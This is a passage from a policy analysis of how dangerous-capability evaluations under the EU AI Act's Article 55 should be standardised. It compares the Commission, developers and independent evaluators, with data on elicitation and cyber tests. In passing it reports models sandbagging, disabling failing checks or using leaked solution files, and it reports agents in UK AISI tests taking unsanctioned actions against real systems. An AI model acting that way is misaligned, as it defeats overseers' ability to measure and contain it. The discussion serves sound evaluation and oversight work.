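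The reference procedures come closer to the "standardised protocols" of Article 55 than anything in the Code. If the AI Office published them, every provider could follow the same rules on attempts, tools and scoring, and officials could compare the results. The private tests can't serve as protocols because providers aren't allowed to see them, but the AI Office can use their hidden tasks to check a provider's claims. Suppose a provider reports that its model solved 14 of 40 hacking tasks, and the Office finds that the same model solves 22 of 40 hidden tasks that seem similarly difficult. The provider would then have to explain whether its elicitation was too weak or the hidden tasks were easier.

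The tender also shows how money and time limit the argument for the Commission. The CBRN budget averages €600,000 a year, which would pay for perhaps a handful of specialists to cover four kinds of weapon and brief the Commission on new developments. The contracts run until about the end of 2028 or early 2029, and on the more optimistic estimate a harmonised standard requested at the end of 2026 could also take effect in early 2029. The AI Office would still have an advantage if it used each tool as soon as it was ready instead of waiting for the complete set.

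Choosing the Commission would also mean relying partly on independent evaluators working under a public contract. Officials choose the risks and accept or reject the results, but people at FAR.AI and SecureBio will probably do much of the detailed design, which makes it less clear whose method this would be.

### One body with several roles

Critics can object that the Commission would write the method, supervise the providers who use it and fine those who depart from it. Suppose the AI Office publishes guidance that a cyber evaluation needs at least 100 tasks. A provider uses 40, the Office concludes that this breaches Article 55, and the Commission imposes a fine. Unless the provider goes to court, nobody outside the Commission has to consider whether 100 was reasonable.

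The Commission has long combined similar roles in competition law, where it issues guidelines, investigates companies and fines them. Under the AI Act, the Court of Justice has unlimited jurisdiction over fines on model providers, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. Court review protects providers against arbitrary fines but is less useful for improving a test, because a judgment may come years later, when the test is out of date. EU judges also usually defer somewhat to the Commission on complex technical questions.

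The scientific panel is a better answer because it can give advice before a dispute begins. The Commission appointed its members in a personal capacity in June 2026. On 23 November they discussed the scope of their first work on evaluations and on each of the main risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. If the panel recommended the 100 tasks and published its reasons, providers could at least see that the number did not come from the officials who enforce it. But the panel only advises, so the Commission could still set its recommendation aside.

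The AI Office works on innovation as well as enforcement, which creates a further conflict. The agenda for the AI Board's meeting of 18 November 2026 began with two summits on innovation, then covered industrial uptake and support for smaller companies. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* mentions neither evaluation methods nor common rules. An office that wants European firms to adopt AI quickly could be tempted to accept milder tests, although its position on marginal-risk clauses gives no sign of that.

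### Guidance without a legal procedure

Informal guidance is quick partly because it skips steps that protect the people it affects, such as the public enquiry on a draft standard or the submission of an implementing act to the member states. At an online workshop in July 2026, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring outside evaluators, and in October it published a report on the result. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the report as the Office's "current views", which may change as the field develops. The Office has planned another workshop, on embedded evaluations, for January 2027.

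A defender of the Commission and its AI Office would point out that providers are free to disagree with their views, which are not binding, and that a young field needs guidance that officials can correct. The process was also more open than a private conversation, because the Office invited applications, selected participants for their expertise and answered concerns in writing.

A provider will seldom ignore the AI Office's current views, because the Office decides whether it has complied. It may spend heavily to rebuild its tests around those views, and the Office may then change its mind six months later. Formal guidelines give a provider some protection, because EU courts have held in competition cases that the Commission cannot depart from its own published rules of conduct without good reason. A provider has much less protection if it relies on views that the Office has expressly marked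 as provisional. The Office could reduce this problem without slowing down much by publishing dated versions, allowing a month for comments and accepting tests that began under the previous version.

### Talks between the regulator and the regulated

A different concern about the Taskforce is that its members are the companies the AI Office supervises. Researchers, consumer groups and evaluators who have not signed the Code have no seat. If several companies told the Office that ten attempts per task were too expensive, it might settle for three without hearing from anyone who thought ten were too few. Providers that chose not to sign would also be absent, even though the Office's reading of "state of the art" could later affect how it judges their alternative methods.

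Regulators need to talk to the people who run the tests. A provider's engineers may be the only ones who know that a planned rule would be impossible to apply to a model that spends three days on a single task. When the Office explains its position to all signatories at once, they also have less reason to fear that a competitor has privately obtained an easier interpretation. These are good reasons to hold the meetings, but they don't justify keeping the companies' arguments from the public. CADE reports the AI Office's position on marginal-risk clauses but not what any signatory argued, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Office resisted pressure or faced none.

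The Advisory Forum could supply the missing voices. On 16 November 2026 it elected two co-chairs, one from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe to represent non-commercial views and one from a Portuguese software company to represent commercial views. But the AI Office asked the Forum's members to discuss AI companions or AI agents, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Agents are relevant to evaluation because many dangerous capabilities appear only when a model can use tools. The Forum could use that topic to ask how many attempts and which tools a test should allow.

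## The case for leaving the method to developers

Developers argue that they should decide how many attempts and which tools a test allows, because they know their models best. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro shows why this is plausible. The model has a mode called Deep Think, which spends extra computing time on reasoning, and an outsider writing a general rule would probably tell evaluators to switch it on. But the model did significantly worse in Google's cyber tests with Deep Think on, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), so evaluators following that rule would have understated its abilities. An outside evaluator could also have found this by trying both modes, but only with access to both.

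### What companies asked for

Companies made their case while experts were still drafting the Code. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a five-page response from April 2025, names no author. According to the German parliament's register of lobbyists, Microsoft's German subsidiary submitted it to the economy ministry on 8 April (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2026).

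Microsoft objected to compulsory outside testing. It argued that Recital 114 lets providers test internally or externally, and that the Code should not remove that choice. It also called evaluation science "nascent" and said few outsiders could assess systemic risk in models, so compulsory outside tests would use up limited safety resources without a clear benefit. Microsoft wanted the Code only to encourage outside tests, and only if the model posed additional risks compared with existing models, the provider lacked the expertise itself, and it could find qualified assessors. Under these conditions, the Code would not encourage a company with a large biosecurity team to seek outside tests for biological risks, however dangerous its model.

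Microsoft also wanted more freedom in internal testing. It opposed requiring qualifications such as a PhD, because in a large company researchers may devise an evaluation that security engineers then run. It wanted to test models only in the languages a provider claims to support. It asked the drafters to remove harmful manipulation from the list of compulsory risks, arguing that it depends heavily on the product built around a model and is hard to measure in the model alone. It thought a planned report on each model, due four weeks after notification, would usually come before the provider had finished training and run the evaluations that matter.

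The final Code made some concessions on evaluators' qualifications and outside testing. Microsoft signed it even though outside testing remained the default and manipulation stayed on the list of systemic risks.

Trade bodies also complained about the burden. Twelve European digital associations found the third draft of the Code of Practice "still insufficient" and its reporting duties too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. eco, the German internet industry's association, called for practical and legally sound rules that leave room for innovation in its *Positionpaper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

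Meta refused to sign the finished Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and objected to the copyright rules in particular. This suggests that xAI could accept the rules on evaluation despite its lack of enthusiasm for the Code.

OpenAI says it was the first US company to sign the Code of Practice. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, it claimed that its existing safety work had helped to inform the Code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a report published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, gives some support to the view that the Code records what developers already did. It matches the safety measures in the Code's third draft with passages from the public documents of more than a dozen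 companies. A matching passage shows that a company had thought of a measure, but not that it carried the measure out well.

Secrecy is another concern. Microsoft raised it about documentation rather than testing, because it did not want to report departures from standard model architecture, exact amounts of training data or its methods for producing synthetic data. The concern applies at least as strongly to outside evaluators who examine a model's internal signals, and Microsoft also opposed the draft's emphasis on such access. It suggested that outsiders could instead contribute to tests that the company runs, or look for flaws in return for a reward. But much useful testing requires no access to internals. An evaluator can give a model network-intrusion tasks and count how many it solves, while learning little about how the company built it.

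Developers who choose their own methods can still agree on a shared one. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) lists the Forum among the places where the company has supported shared research and clearer evaluation standards. If the members agreed to give models ten attempts at each hacking task, their rule could reasonably be called "standardised" in the sense of Article 55, because several expert teams would use it. But the members would also share an interest in keeping the test cheap.

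### Proportionality in EU law

OpenAI asks in the same statement for "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based" rules. Proportionality has a more exact meaning in EU law, and *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model evaluations. The article came out of the AI Office's workshops with evaluators. Several of its authors work for the Office, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

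The principle of proportionality limits what a regulator may demand, and it binds the Commission even where the Act does not mention it. Any particular evaluation the AI Office requires must therefore be suitable, necessary and balanced.

An evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk to be worth requiring. Mougan and colleagues propose four criteria: the evaluation should be realistic, sensitive enough to detect changes in ability, specific to the risk, and rigorous as a measurement. A hacking test on which every new model scores 98 per cent is not sensitive enough, even if it is well built.

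An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as informative and less burdensome. The burden includes money, computing power, staff time and intrusion into the provider's business, such as access to sensitive parts of the model. If one test costs €50,000 and another costs €80,000 but reveals nothing more about the risk, the AI Office could not insist on the more expensive one. If the more expensive test did reveal more, both could be necessary, each for the level of information it provides.

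Balance means the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit. Whether it does depends on how dangerous the model seems, how confident the evaluators are in that estimate, and how large the provider is. Mougan and colleagues would also consider how far a provider's constraints are "self-inflicted", so a company could not easily argue that a four-week test was excessive because it had already announced a launch in three weeks.

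### Lighter tests first

Mougan and colleagues suggest that evaluators start with tests that need few resources and move to more demanding ones if the results warrant it. In their simplified example, an attacker uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. Three existing sets of tasks could serve as the steps.

1. **HonestCyberEval** gives the model the segments of code that contain planted flaws. It is cheap to set up and run. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success proves little.
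2. **BountyBench** is closer to how security experts work and covers more of the attack, so evaluators can see where the model gets stuck. It takes more computing and several connected systems.
3. **CyberGym** has a larger and more varied collection of flaws, which gives firmer statistics. It appears to be the most expensive of the three.

A provider would go beyond the first step if the model did well, if the results were unclear, or if other evidence pointed to a higher risk. It would stop once it was confident enough in its estimate of the risk. Suppose the three steps cost €5,000, €50,000 and €500,000 per model. If ten models take the first test, four go on to the second and one to the third, the total is €750,000. Giving all ten the most expensive test would cost €5 million.

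The saving would be much smaller for the models that Article 55 covers, because the light tests are now too easy for many of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96 per cent of a 35-task selection from Cybench, a hacking benchmark, at the first attempt. A model like that would go almost straight to the expensive tests. The tiers would help most with smaller or cheaper versions.

A light test can also end the process too early if poor prompts or deliberate underperformance by the model keep a dangerous model's score too low to trigger the next step. Careful elicitation therefore matters most at the step where a provider expects to spend least. The Code exempts its "lighter-touch" evaluations from the elicitation rules in Appendix 3.2, so a provider that wanted to rely on a light test in its full risk assessment would have to elicit more thoroughly than in its routine checks. It would also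 need to decide in advance which score triggers the next step, or it could reinterpret an inconvenient result as an all-clear. The precautionary principle, which is also part of EU law, favours further testing while evaluators are still in doubt.

Proportionality gives developers less freedom than their submissions asked for. It protects them from needlessly expensive tests, but the regulator largely decides which tests those are. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still lack good ways to compare how informative two evaluations are. If a provider claims that its €50,000 test is as good as the one the AI Office prefers, the two sides will probably have to rely on judgement.

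### What companies disclose about elicitation

OpenAI published its July 2026 statement two days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. In it, the company refers to its system cards (the reports developers publish with new models), its outside red-teamers and its two governance frameworks. One of these, the Frontier Governance Framework, is meant to explain how OpenAI's practices fit the Code. The statement does not go through the Code measure by measure, so it is little help for finding out how many attempts OpenAI gives a model.

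The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) allows a more direct comparison. The institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, collected public documents on eight companies up to 8 November 2025 and sent them a questionnaire, which five returned. One of the index's 35 indicators was how clearly each company explains its elicitation. The institute printed a summary of Appendix 3.2 beside the answers as a reference for its expert graders, not as a pass mark.

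Three companies explained their elicitation in some detail, as the Future of Life Institute sets out in its table for this indicator.

| Technique | Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | OpenAI (GPT-5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | 5 on long virology tasks | 12 on hacking challenges and simulated networks | 10 to 50 in cyber tests, 50 in tests for deception |
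| Tools | CBRN and cyber tests | Cyber tests | Cyber tests |
| Scaffolding | Cyber tests | Used, but tests not specified | Cyber, AI research and deception tests |
| Improved prompts | CBRN tests, after studying failures | Used, but tests not specified | CBRN and cyber tests |
| Helpful-only version | CBRN tests | Used, but tests not specified | Not listed |

A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten would pass a task about 72 per cent of the time with 12 attempts and more than 99 per cent of the time with 50.

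The table lists only "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Of these five, only xAI had signed the Safety and Security chapter. A company with this entry may still have done elicitation. Elsewhere in the same index, the institute records that xAI ran its cyber tests on Grok 4 with an agent harness, a kind of scaffolding. So the indicator measures what companies disclose, and it seems to miss some disclosures.

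### The evaluations of 2026

The institute's 2026 index covers evidence up to 3 June and summarises newer system cards. It records the following cyber offence evaluations at three signatories of the Code.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own tests | Cybench, 1,507 CyberGym tasks, and attacks on the Firefox browser | Hacking challenges, 15 simulated networks, and an open-ended search for flaws in well-protected software | 50 challenges on key attack skills, and a harder set that simulates whole attacks |
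| Outside testers | UK AI Security Institute | The security firm Irregular, and the US and UK government institutes | Third parties, not named |
| Company's conclusion | Roughly as capable as its predecessor | "High" capability, but below "Critical" | Above the early-warning level, but below the danger threshold |

The companies' own tests have almost nothing in common, so nobody could rank the three models from the results. There is more overlap in biology, where Anthropic and Google both used a virology test from SecureBio and OpenAI used 350 unpublished questions from the same organisation. Companies can evidently converge on a tool without a standard requiring it, at least when a specialist supplies the tool.

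Anthropic and OpenAI both report that the older hacking challenges are now too easy for their models. This is good evidence for the developers' claim that prescriptive rules quickly become outdated, since a standard that relied on such challenges in 2025 would have been nearly useless by mid-2026.

The system cards also describe limits that are harder to fix with new tasks. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Opus 4.7 had crossed its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, and concluded that the model needed strong protections. To judge whether the model could automate AI research, Anthropic used the trend in the model's general capabilities and a qualitative judgement by the official responsible for the company's safety policy, who had talked to staff and observed their work. It did not rely on its task-based tests for this judgement.

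OpenAI said its tests of AI self-improvement give a lower bound on what GPT-5.5 can do. Google acknowledged that written tests measure practical laboratory skill poorly, and it drew on preliminary results from a human uplift trial by Panoplia, an outside laboratory. In November 2025 the institute had found no uplift trial at any of the eight companies. Google also changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests, though it described the changes.

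Some signatories published much less. xAI reported benchmark scores for Grok 4.1 without assigning the model a risk level, and the institute found no mention of Mistral Large 3 being tested for biological, cyber or AI research risks. This does not establish a breach of the Code, because the full Model Report is not public and Mistral must provide one only if its model has systemic risk.

### Who checks the developer's method

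A company that chooses the evaluation method sets the test its own model has to pass. The Future of Life Institute argued in its 2025 index that developers have an incentive to under-report alarming results or choose lenient conditions, since a bad result can mean an expensive delay. They can do this without falsifying anything. Suppose a provider sets its danger threshold at 40 per cent of its hacking tasks, and the model solves 17 of 40 with ten attempts at each task but 11 with three. If the provider decides that three attempts are more realistic, the model's score falls from 42.5 to 27.5 per cent and the provider can launch it.

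The companies' record on voluntary limits makes this worry more serious. In its 2026 index, the institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings to suggest that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. Although the pledges concerned how to respond to danger rather than how to test for it, a company that is reluctant to pause also has a reason to prefer a test whose results would not require a pause.

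Developers can reply that documentation and outside review keep them honest. The Code requires the provider to describe its elicitation to the AI Office, so an official could notice the three attempts and ask for the other result. Companies also sometimes publish unflattering findings. OpenAI, for example, reported that GPT-5.5 seemed "slightly more misaligned" than earlier models, though it found no evidence of severe cases. But a report can only describe the tests the company ran. If nobody at the company connected the model to a particular hacking tool, the official will not learn from the report what the model could have done with it.

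Outside testing is the stronger part of the reply because an outside tester might try that tool. But it leaves the company's own evaluation largely unexamined. A reviewer would have to read the logs, check the scoring and judge whether the company's conclusion follows from the results. The institute looked for independent reviews of this kind in November 2025 and found none at any of the eight companies.

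The reply is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's request in April 2025 for more freedom over the method and for outside assessment to be voluntary. The AI Office can more easily trust a company's choice of three attempts if an outsider is free to try ten. If companies do all the testing themselves, the Office has a much stronger reason to prescribe the number of attempts.

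## The case for methods made by independent evaluators and public institutes

An outside evaluator that sells no models has no launch date to meet, so it has less reason to give a model three attempts at a task instead of ten. If it tests models from several companies, it also learns which test settings matter only for some models. Supporters of independent evaluation therefore want experienced evaluators to develop good practice first, and regulators and standards bodies to adopt it once it has been shown to work.

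This may already have happened to some extent. In November 2024, researchers funded through RAND, an American research organisation, argued in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* that evaluations should have internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability (roughly, that other organisations can use them too). The final Code requires the first three. Its drafters may have chosen those three independently, since most of the list is ordinary experimental science.

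The US government has a more deliberate way to turn practice into formal standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its measurement agency, runs a consortium in which one group writes "zero drafts" on AI testing. NIST describes these as preliminary standards, made as thorough as possible before they enter the formal process led by the private sector. A good zero draft on model evaluation could save a European committee much of the drafting time that EN 18286 took.

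### RAND's suggestions and the International Network

RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may give an evaluation the three qualities the Code requires. It covers human uplift studies and benchmarks, adds advice that applies to many kinds of test, and follows an evaluation through design, implementation, execution and documentation. RAND wrote it partly for providers with duties under Article 55. It draws on fields such as statistics, psychology and biology, where experiments have a much longer history than in AI evaluation.

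Public institutes have since agreed on more official guidance for automated tests. In July 2026, shortly before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document for outside evaluators. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later met under its current name in San Diego, with the UK as coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

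The EU takes part in this work directly. The AI Office helped run the joint cybersecurity exercise of July 2025. Its Safety Unit has also contributed to a series of posts on good evaluation practice, alongside the French, Canadian and Singaporean members, according to *What information should AI evaluators share?* from ISED, Canada's industry ministry. The best-practice document cites Appendix 3 of the Code and refers evaluators to RAND for the design of uplift studies. A provider that followed it would have a strong argument that its benchmark protocol was "standardised" in the sense of widely shared among experts.

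### The four stages in practice

The International Network's document shows concretely what each of RAND's stages can involve for a benchmark. For uplift studies, many of the corresponding steps come from ordinary trial statistics.

When evaluators design a test, the International Network advises them to define precisely the ability they want to measure, record what the test leaves out and check that the best models do not already solve nearly all of it. It also recommends a power analysis, which calculates how large a sample must be to detect an effect of a given size. For an uplift study, the required sample can be expensive. Suppose 20 per cent of amateurs would succeed at a task with the internet alone, and 40 per cent would succeed if they also had a model. A study with 50 people in each group would fail to find a statistically significant effect about four times in ten. Halving that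 risk would take about 80 people in each group.

The designers also have to agree on what uplift means. Some organisations count any improvement in human performance, while others count only help for people who want to cause harm. A study of how much a model speeds up legitimate biology research would count under the broad meaning but provide little evidence about whether the model helps people make weapons.

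To implement the design, evaluators write prompts, code and scoring rules. The International Network says scoring should be the same for every model, but the prompts and settings used to produce the answers may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, evaluators could use whichever reasoning mode did better and score the answers as they would for any other model.

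They could still fool themselves by adjusting the prompts until the model did well on those particular tasks. To prevent this, the International Network recommends dividing the tasks into three sets that do not overlap. It suggests two to five tasks for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. With 40 hacking tasks, that could mean 3, 28 and 9. If the model then solved 3 of the last 9, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 12 to 65 per cent, which is too wide to show whether the model is above a danger threshold of 50 per cent. The International Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and considers the absolute size of the sets more important. But an evaluator who applied them and wanted 40 tasks for the final score would need about 130 to 200 in total.

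Uplift studies have further problems at this stage, because participants need suitable tasks and the model must stay the same while they work. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about such difficulties for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*. The paper describes solutions that include shared task libraries and versioned infrastructure, so that later evaluators can tell exactly what an earlier study used.

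Evaluators begin with small runs to find faults before they spend the full budget. They read transcripts because a model can score highly without doing the task. It might look up the answers online, disable a check that it is failing, or find a solution file left in the test environment. When another model grades the answers, evaluators should compare its grades with human ones on a representative sample. They should also compare early scores with the developer's published figures, since a company hosting the model may run a compressed, weaker version. In an uplift study, it is also useful to check whether the comparison group worked without the model, because if some members secretly used a chatbot, the measured uplift would probably be too small.

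The documentation should include full logs, the model version, the settings and the elicitation choices that evaluators tried and rejected. The International Network also considers it best practice for evaluators to preregister their experiments, which means writing them down, approving them and even drafting the report before getting access to the model. This would make it harder to choose convenient conditions afterwards. For example, a provider that had registered ten attempts per task could not quietly switch to three when ten produced an alarming score.

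### Where the shared guidance stops

The International Network sets few fixed numbers in its guidance. It tells evaluators to balance the number of tasks and repetitions against their budget, and leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. An official who thought 40 tasks were too few could cite the guidance to demand a power analysis, but not to demand 100 tasks.

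The document's scope is a bigger limitation. It covers only automated evaluations that use existing test sets, mostly to measure capabilities. It excludes red-teaming, agent evaluations, uplift studies and tests of how a model tends to behave, as well as the construction of new tests and the interpretation of results. Article 55 requires adversarial testing, and many of the cyber tests that companies ran in 2026 used agents. A provider could therefore follow every recommendation and still have no shared protocol for some of its most important evaluations.

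Other publications fill some of these gaps. For agents, the International Network refers to an example protocol by METR, an independent evaluator, and to NIST AI 800-2. NIST says its document covers only automated benchmarks of language models and agents, and the practices in it are preliminary. The UK AI Security Institute has published its approach to elicitation, along with evidence that models solve more hacking tasks when evaluators allow a larger computing budget. It has also written a paper with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation on how to analyse evaluation logs.

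The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for more work on testing complete applications, because people encounter a model's risks through them. This is an awkward fit for Article 55, whose duty concerns the model, but the tools a model has can determine whether it completes an attack.

According to *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026), the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for how outside evaluators work, including their independence, access and transparency. A company and an evaluator could use it to negotiate a contract, but they would still have to choose the tests.

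### An outside index of the Code's four risks

In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the Code's four specified risks before anyone had standardised the method. Their EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index grades 18 models from nine companies on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. The software runs on Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

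Each item goes through three stages. The model first answers the published version, but the score on this version does not count towards the grade because the item may have been in its training data. The pipeline then varies the request in four ways, for example by changing the wording or framing, while trying to keep the harm the same. Finally, it places the request in a simulated workplace with documents, earlier messages and pressure to finish the task.

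Users of the dashboard can average the results or count only the worst response to each item. A model that responds safely to four of the five changed versions and helps with the fifth might score 80 on average but 0 in the worst case. Across the 18 models, scores fell by 14 to 37 points when only the worst response counted. An attacker can rephrase a request, so the worst case is probably closer to deliberate misuse, while the average better describes ordinary use.

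The user also decides how much a model's general capability should count against it. With a safety score *s*, a capability score *c* and a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the final score is s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w. A capable, cautious model might have *s* = 80 and *c* = 50, and a weak, careless one *s* = 40 and *c* = 20. At *w* = 0, capability does not count and the cautious model leads 80 to 40. At *w* = 0.5 it leads only about 63 to 57, and at *w* = 1 it loses 50 to 80. No experiment can establish the right weight, and a regulator that adopted a single score would have to defend its choice of weight.

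In the overview published by Emmerson and colleagues, Anthropic has the highest overall score, 73.5 out of 100, and Mistral the lowest, 17.9. Harmful manipulation is the weakest area for seven of the nine companies. The overview is one of the few sources that cover all four risks with the same tests for every company, including companies that publish little about their own evaluations.

The checks on the method were fairly encouraging. Two language models graded the open-ended answers, and they agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. This comparison matters because the grading models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the highest scores. A blind audit found that 83 per cent of the sampled rewrites preserved the original harm. The other 17 per cent could distort the worst-case score in particular, because a single faulty rewrite can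 determine an item's lowest result.

The index mostly records how models respond to harmful requests. The Code also requires evaluators to draw out the most a model can do, so the index does not amount to an evaluation under Article 55. Emmerson and colleagues do not claim to measure legal compliance or all systemic risk. In their small survey, only 10 of 21 users agreed that they understood what the scores do not represent, so a letter grade could easily mislead the public. The index is more useful as an outside check, for instance when a company reports strong safeguards but its model often complies with harmful requests once they are rephrased.

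### One report for several regulators

Methods that institutes in ten jurisdictions share could also spare providers from repeating their tests. Christoph argues that the AI Office should require every Model Report to include a standard summary listing the model version, the evaluators' access, the elicitation methods, the statistical tests and the hazards covered. For red-teaming, the provider would also disclose who tested the model, for how long and under what constraints. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then judge whether the evaluation met the regulator's requirements without commissioning another one.

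Christoph would standardise the reporting and leave evaluators free to use different methods. A reporting standard is easier to agree on than a common test, but it would not make the scores comparable. The AI Office has already hired contractors to write reference procedures and reporting templates, so it could include Christoph's summary in that work.

Companies can keep the same model in every market and change only the paperwork, which weakens the commercial argument that they will adopt the EU's format everywhere if one package is cheaper than five. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, describe this option as a reason to doubt that the Act's influence will spread by itself. They also report the counterargument that the Code's safety measures apply to the whole model, which makes a separate version for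 each market expensive. This argument seems stronger for safeguards and tests than for reports, since a provider can easily send a full report to Brussels and a short one elsewhere.

Differences between laws limit how well one report can serve several jurisdictions. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the Act's threshold. It also ties duties to "catastrophic risk", a category with no direct counterpart in the Act. A good European evaluation of harmful manipulation might therefore be of little use to a California official, even if the provider had documented it clearly.

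Schwab and colleagues studied a sample of jurisdictions that excludes the United States and China. They found that, as of 30 July 2026, only the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Almost every evaluation body they examined lacked the power to act on its findings. If such a body discovers that a model helps amateurs with a dangerous task, it can tell the developer and perhaps publish the result, but it cannot order a change. The Commission has enforcement powers but relies on contractors for much of its evaluation expertise. If it accepted good foreign evaluations as evidence, it would gain expertise it lacks, and the institutes' findings would have legal consequences in at least one large market.

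Signatories of the Code already submit Model Reports to the AI Office, and they could include British or Japanese evaluations in these reports without a new treaty.

### Whether the EU can rely on these evaluators

There are few qualified evaluators, and careful evaluations take time. METR (2026) published one researcher's lessons from a randomised trial, run in summer 2025, that tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. One lesson was that in-depth studies often take too long to fit commercial release cycles.

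This is a serious problem for testing every new model, but less so for defining the method, because a few good teams can write a protocol that company staff and newer evaluators then follow. The International Network wrote its document partly for people entering the field. Still, the specialists who could write the protocols are often the ones who run the urgent tests.

Experienced evaluators also have accidents. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 events across ten evaluation runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people, according to Schwab and colleagues. Two developers published similar accounts that month. Even a leading institute did not always get containment right, so a protocol for agents needs strict rules on it.

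Many of the leading evaluators are outside the EU, and their governments' priorities can change. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes how the Trump administration removed "safety" from the names of both the American institute and NIST's consortium. The consortium's new aims include promoting American AI technology. If the AI Office automatically followed American guidance, the next version could neglect a risk the Code covers. The Office could protect itself by adopting a specific dated version and keeping it if the next one was worse. The EU and France can also use the International Network to influence the shared text before it is published.

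The objection that evaluators depend on developers is harder to answer. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) described evaluations as voluntary and noted that evaluators without existing relationships with companies had limited access. An evaluator that needs early access to the next model may hesitate to insist on a test the company dislikes. The Code has helped by requiring signatories to give outside evaluators adequate access, but companies still choose among qualified evaluators and usually pay them.

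Public and charitable money reduces this dependence but does not remove every influence. NIST's consortium has included Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*. RAND lists Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn among the philanthropic sponsors of its suggestions. Such donors do not need a provider's permission to fund a study, but they can affect which risks receive attention. For example, a protocol for testing biological weapons risks may attract money more easily than one for testing discrimination.

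European legislators also have no authority over most of these organisations. The European Parliament can question the Commission about a bad test but cannot dismiss the head of a British institute. Some of the work is also hard to follow. FedScoop reported that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) proposes linking the International Network with the UN's scientific panel on AI, which all 193 member states established. That would bring more countries into decisions about what to measure, but a European provider or citizen would still have nowhere to appeal.

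Supporters can reply that an evaluator's protocol binds nobody until a European institution adopts it. The Commission would have to explain why it had accepted the protocol, and providers could go to court to challenge any fine that relied on it. This reply works only if officials examine the protocol before they adopt it.

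## Whether evaluation methods are ready to be standardised

Officials who examine an evaluator's protocol have to decide whether the method is good enough to be made binding. The four views differ on this question. A European standards committee needs stable methods, because the Commission's checklist requires tests to be reproducible and free of arbitrary choices. Supporters of the AI Office can accept less stable methods, since the Office could replace its guidance within weeks. Microsoft cited the field's immaturity when it asked for more freedom, while many independent evaluators think shared guidance would help the field mature.

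Evaluators could probably agree now on how to report a test, analyse the results, document the work and keep the model away from real networks. They are much further from agreeing on which tasks to use, how much effort to put into eliciting a model's capabilities, and the score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

### One model and three results

In June 2026, METR (2026) summarised its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated the model's ability at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending only on how it scored cheating.

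These figures are 50 per cent time horizons, a measure that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. A model's time horizon is the length of task it should complete half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need, not the time the model takes. METR calculates the time horizon in three steps.

1. Skilled contractors attempt the tasks, most of which involve software. METR averages their successful times to get the length of each task, and uses estimates where it has no reliable times.
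2. The model attempts each task several times, and METR scores each run as a pass or a fail.
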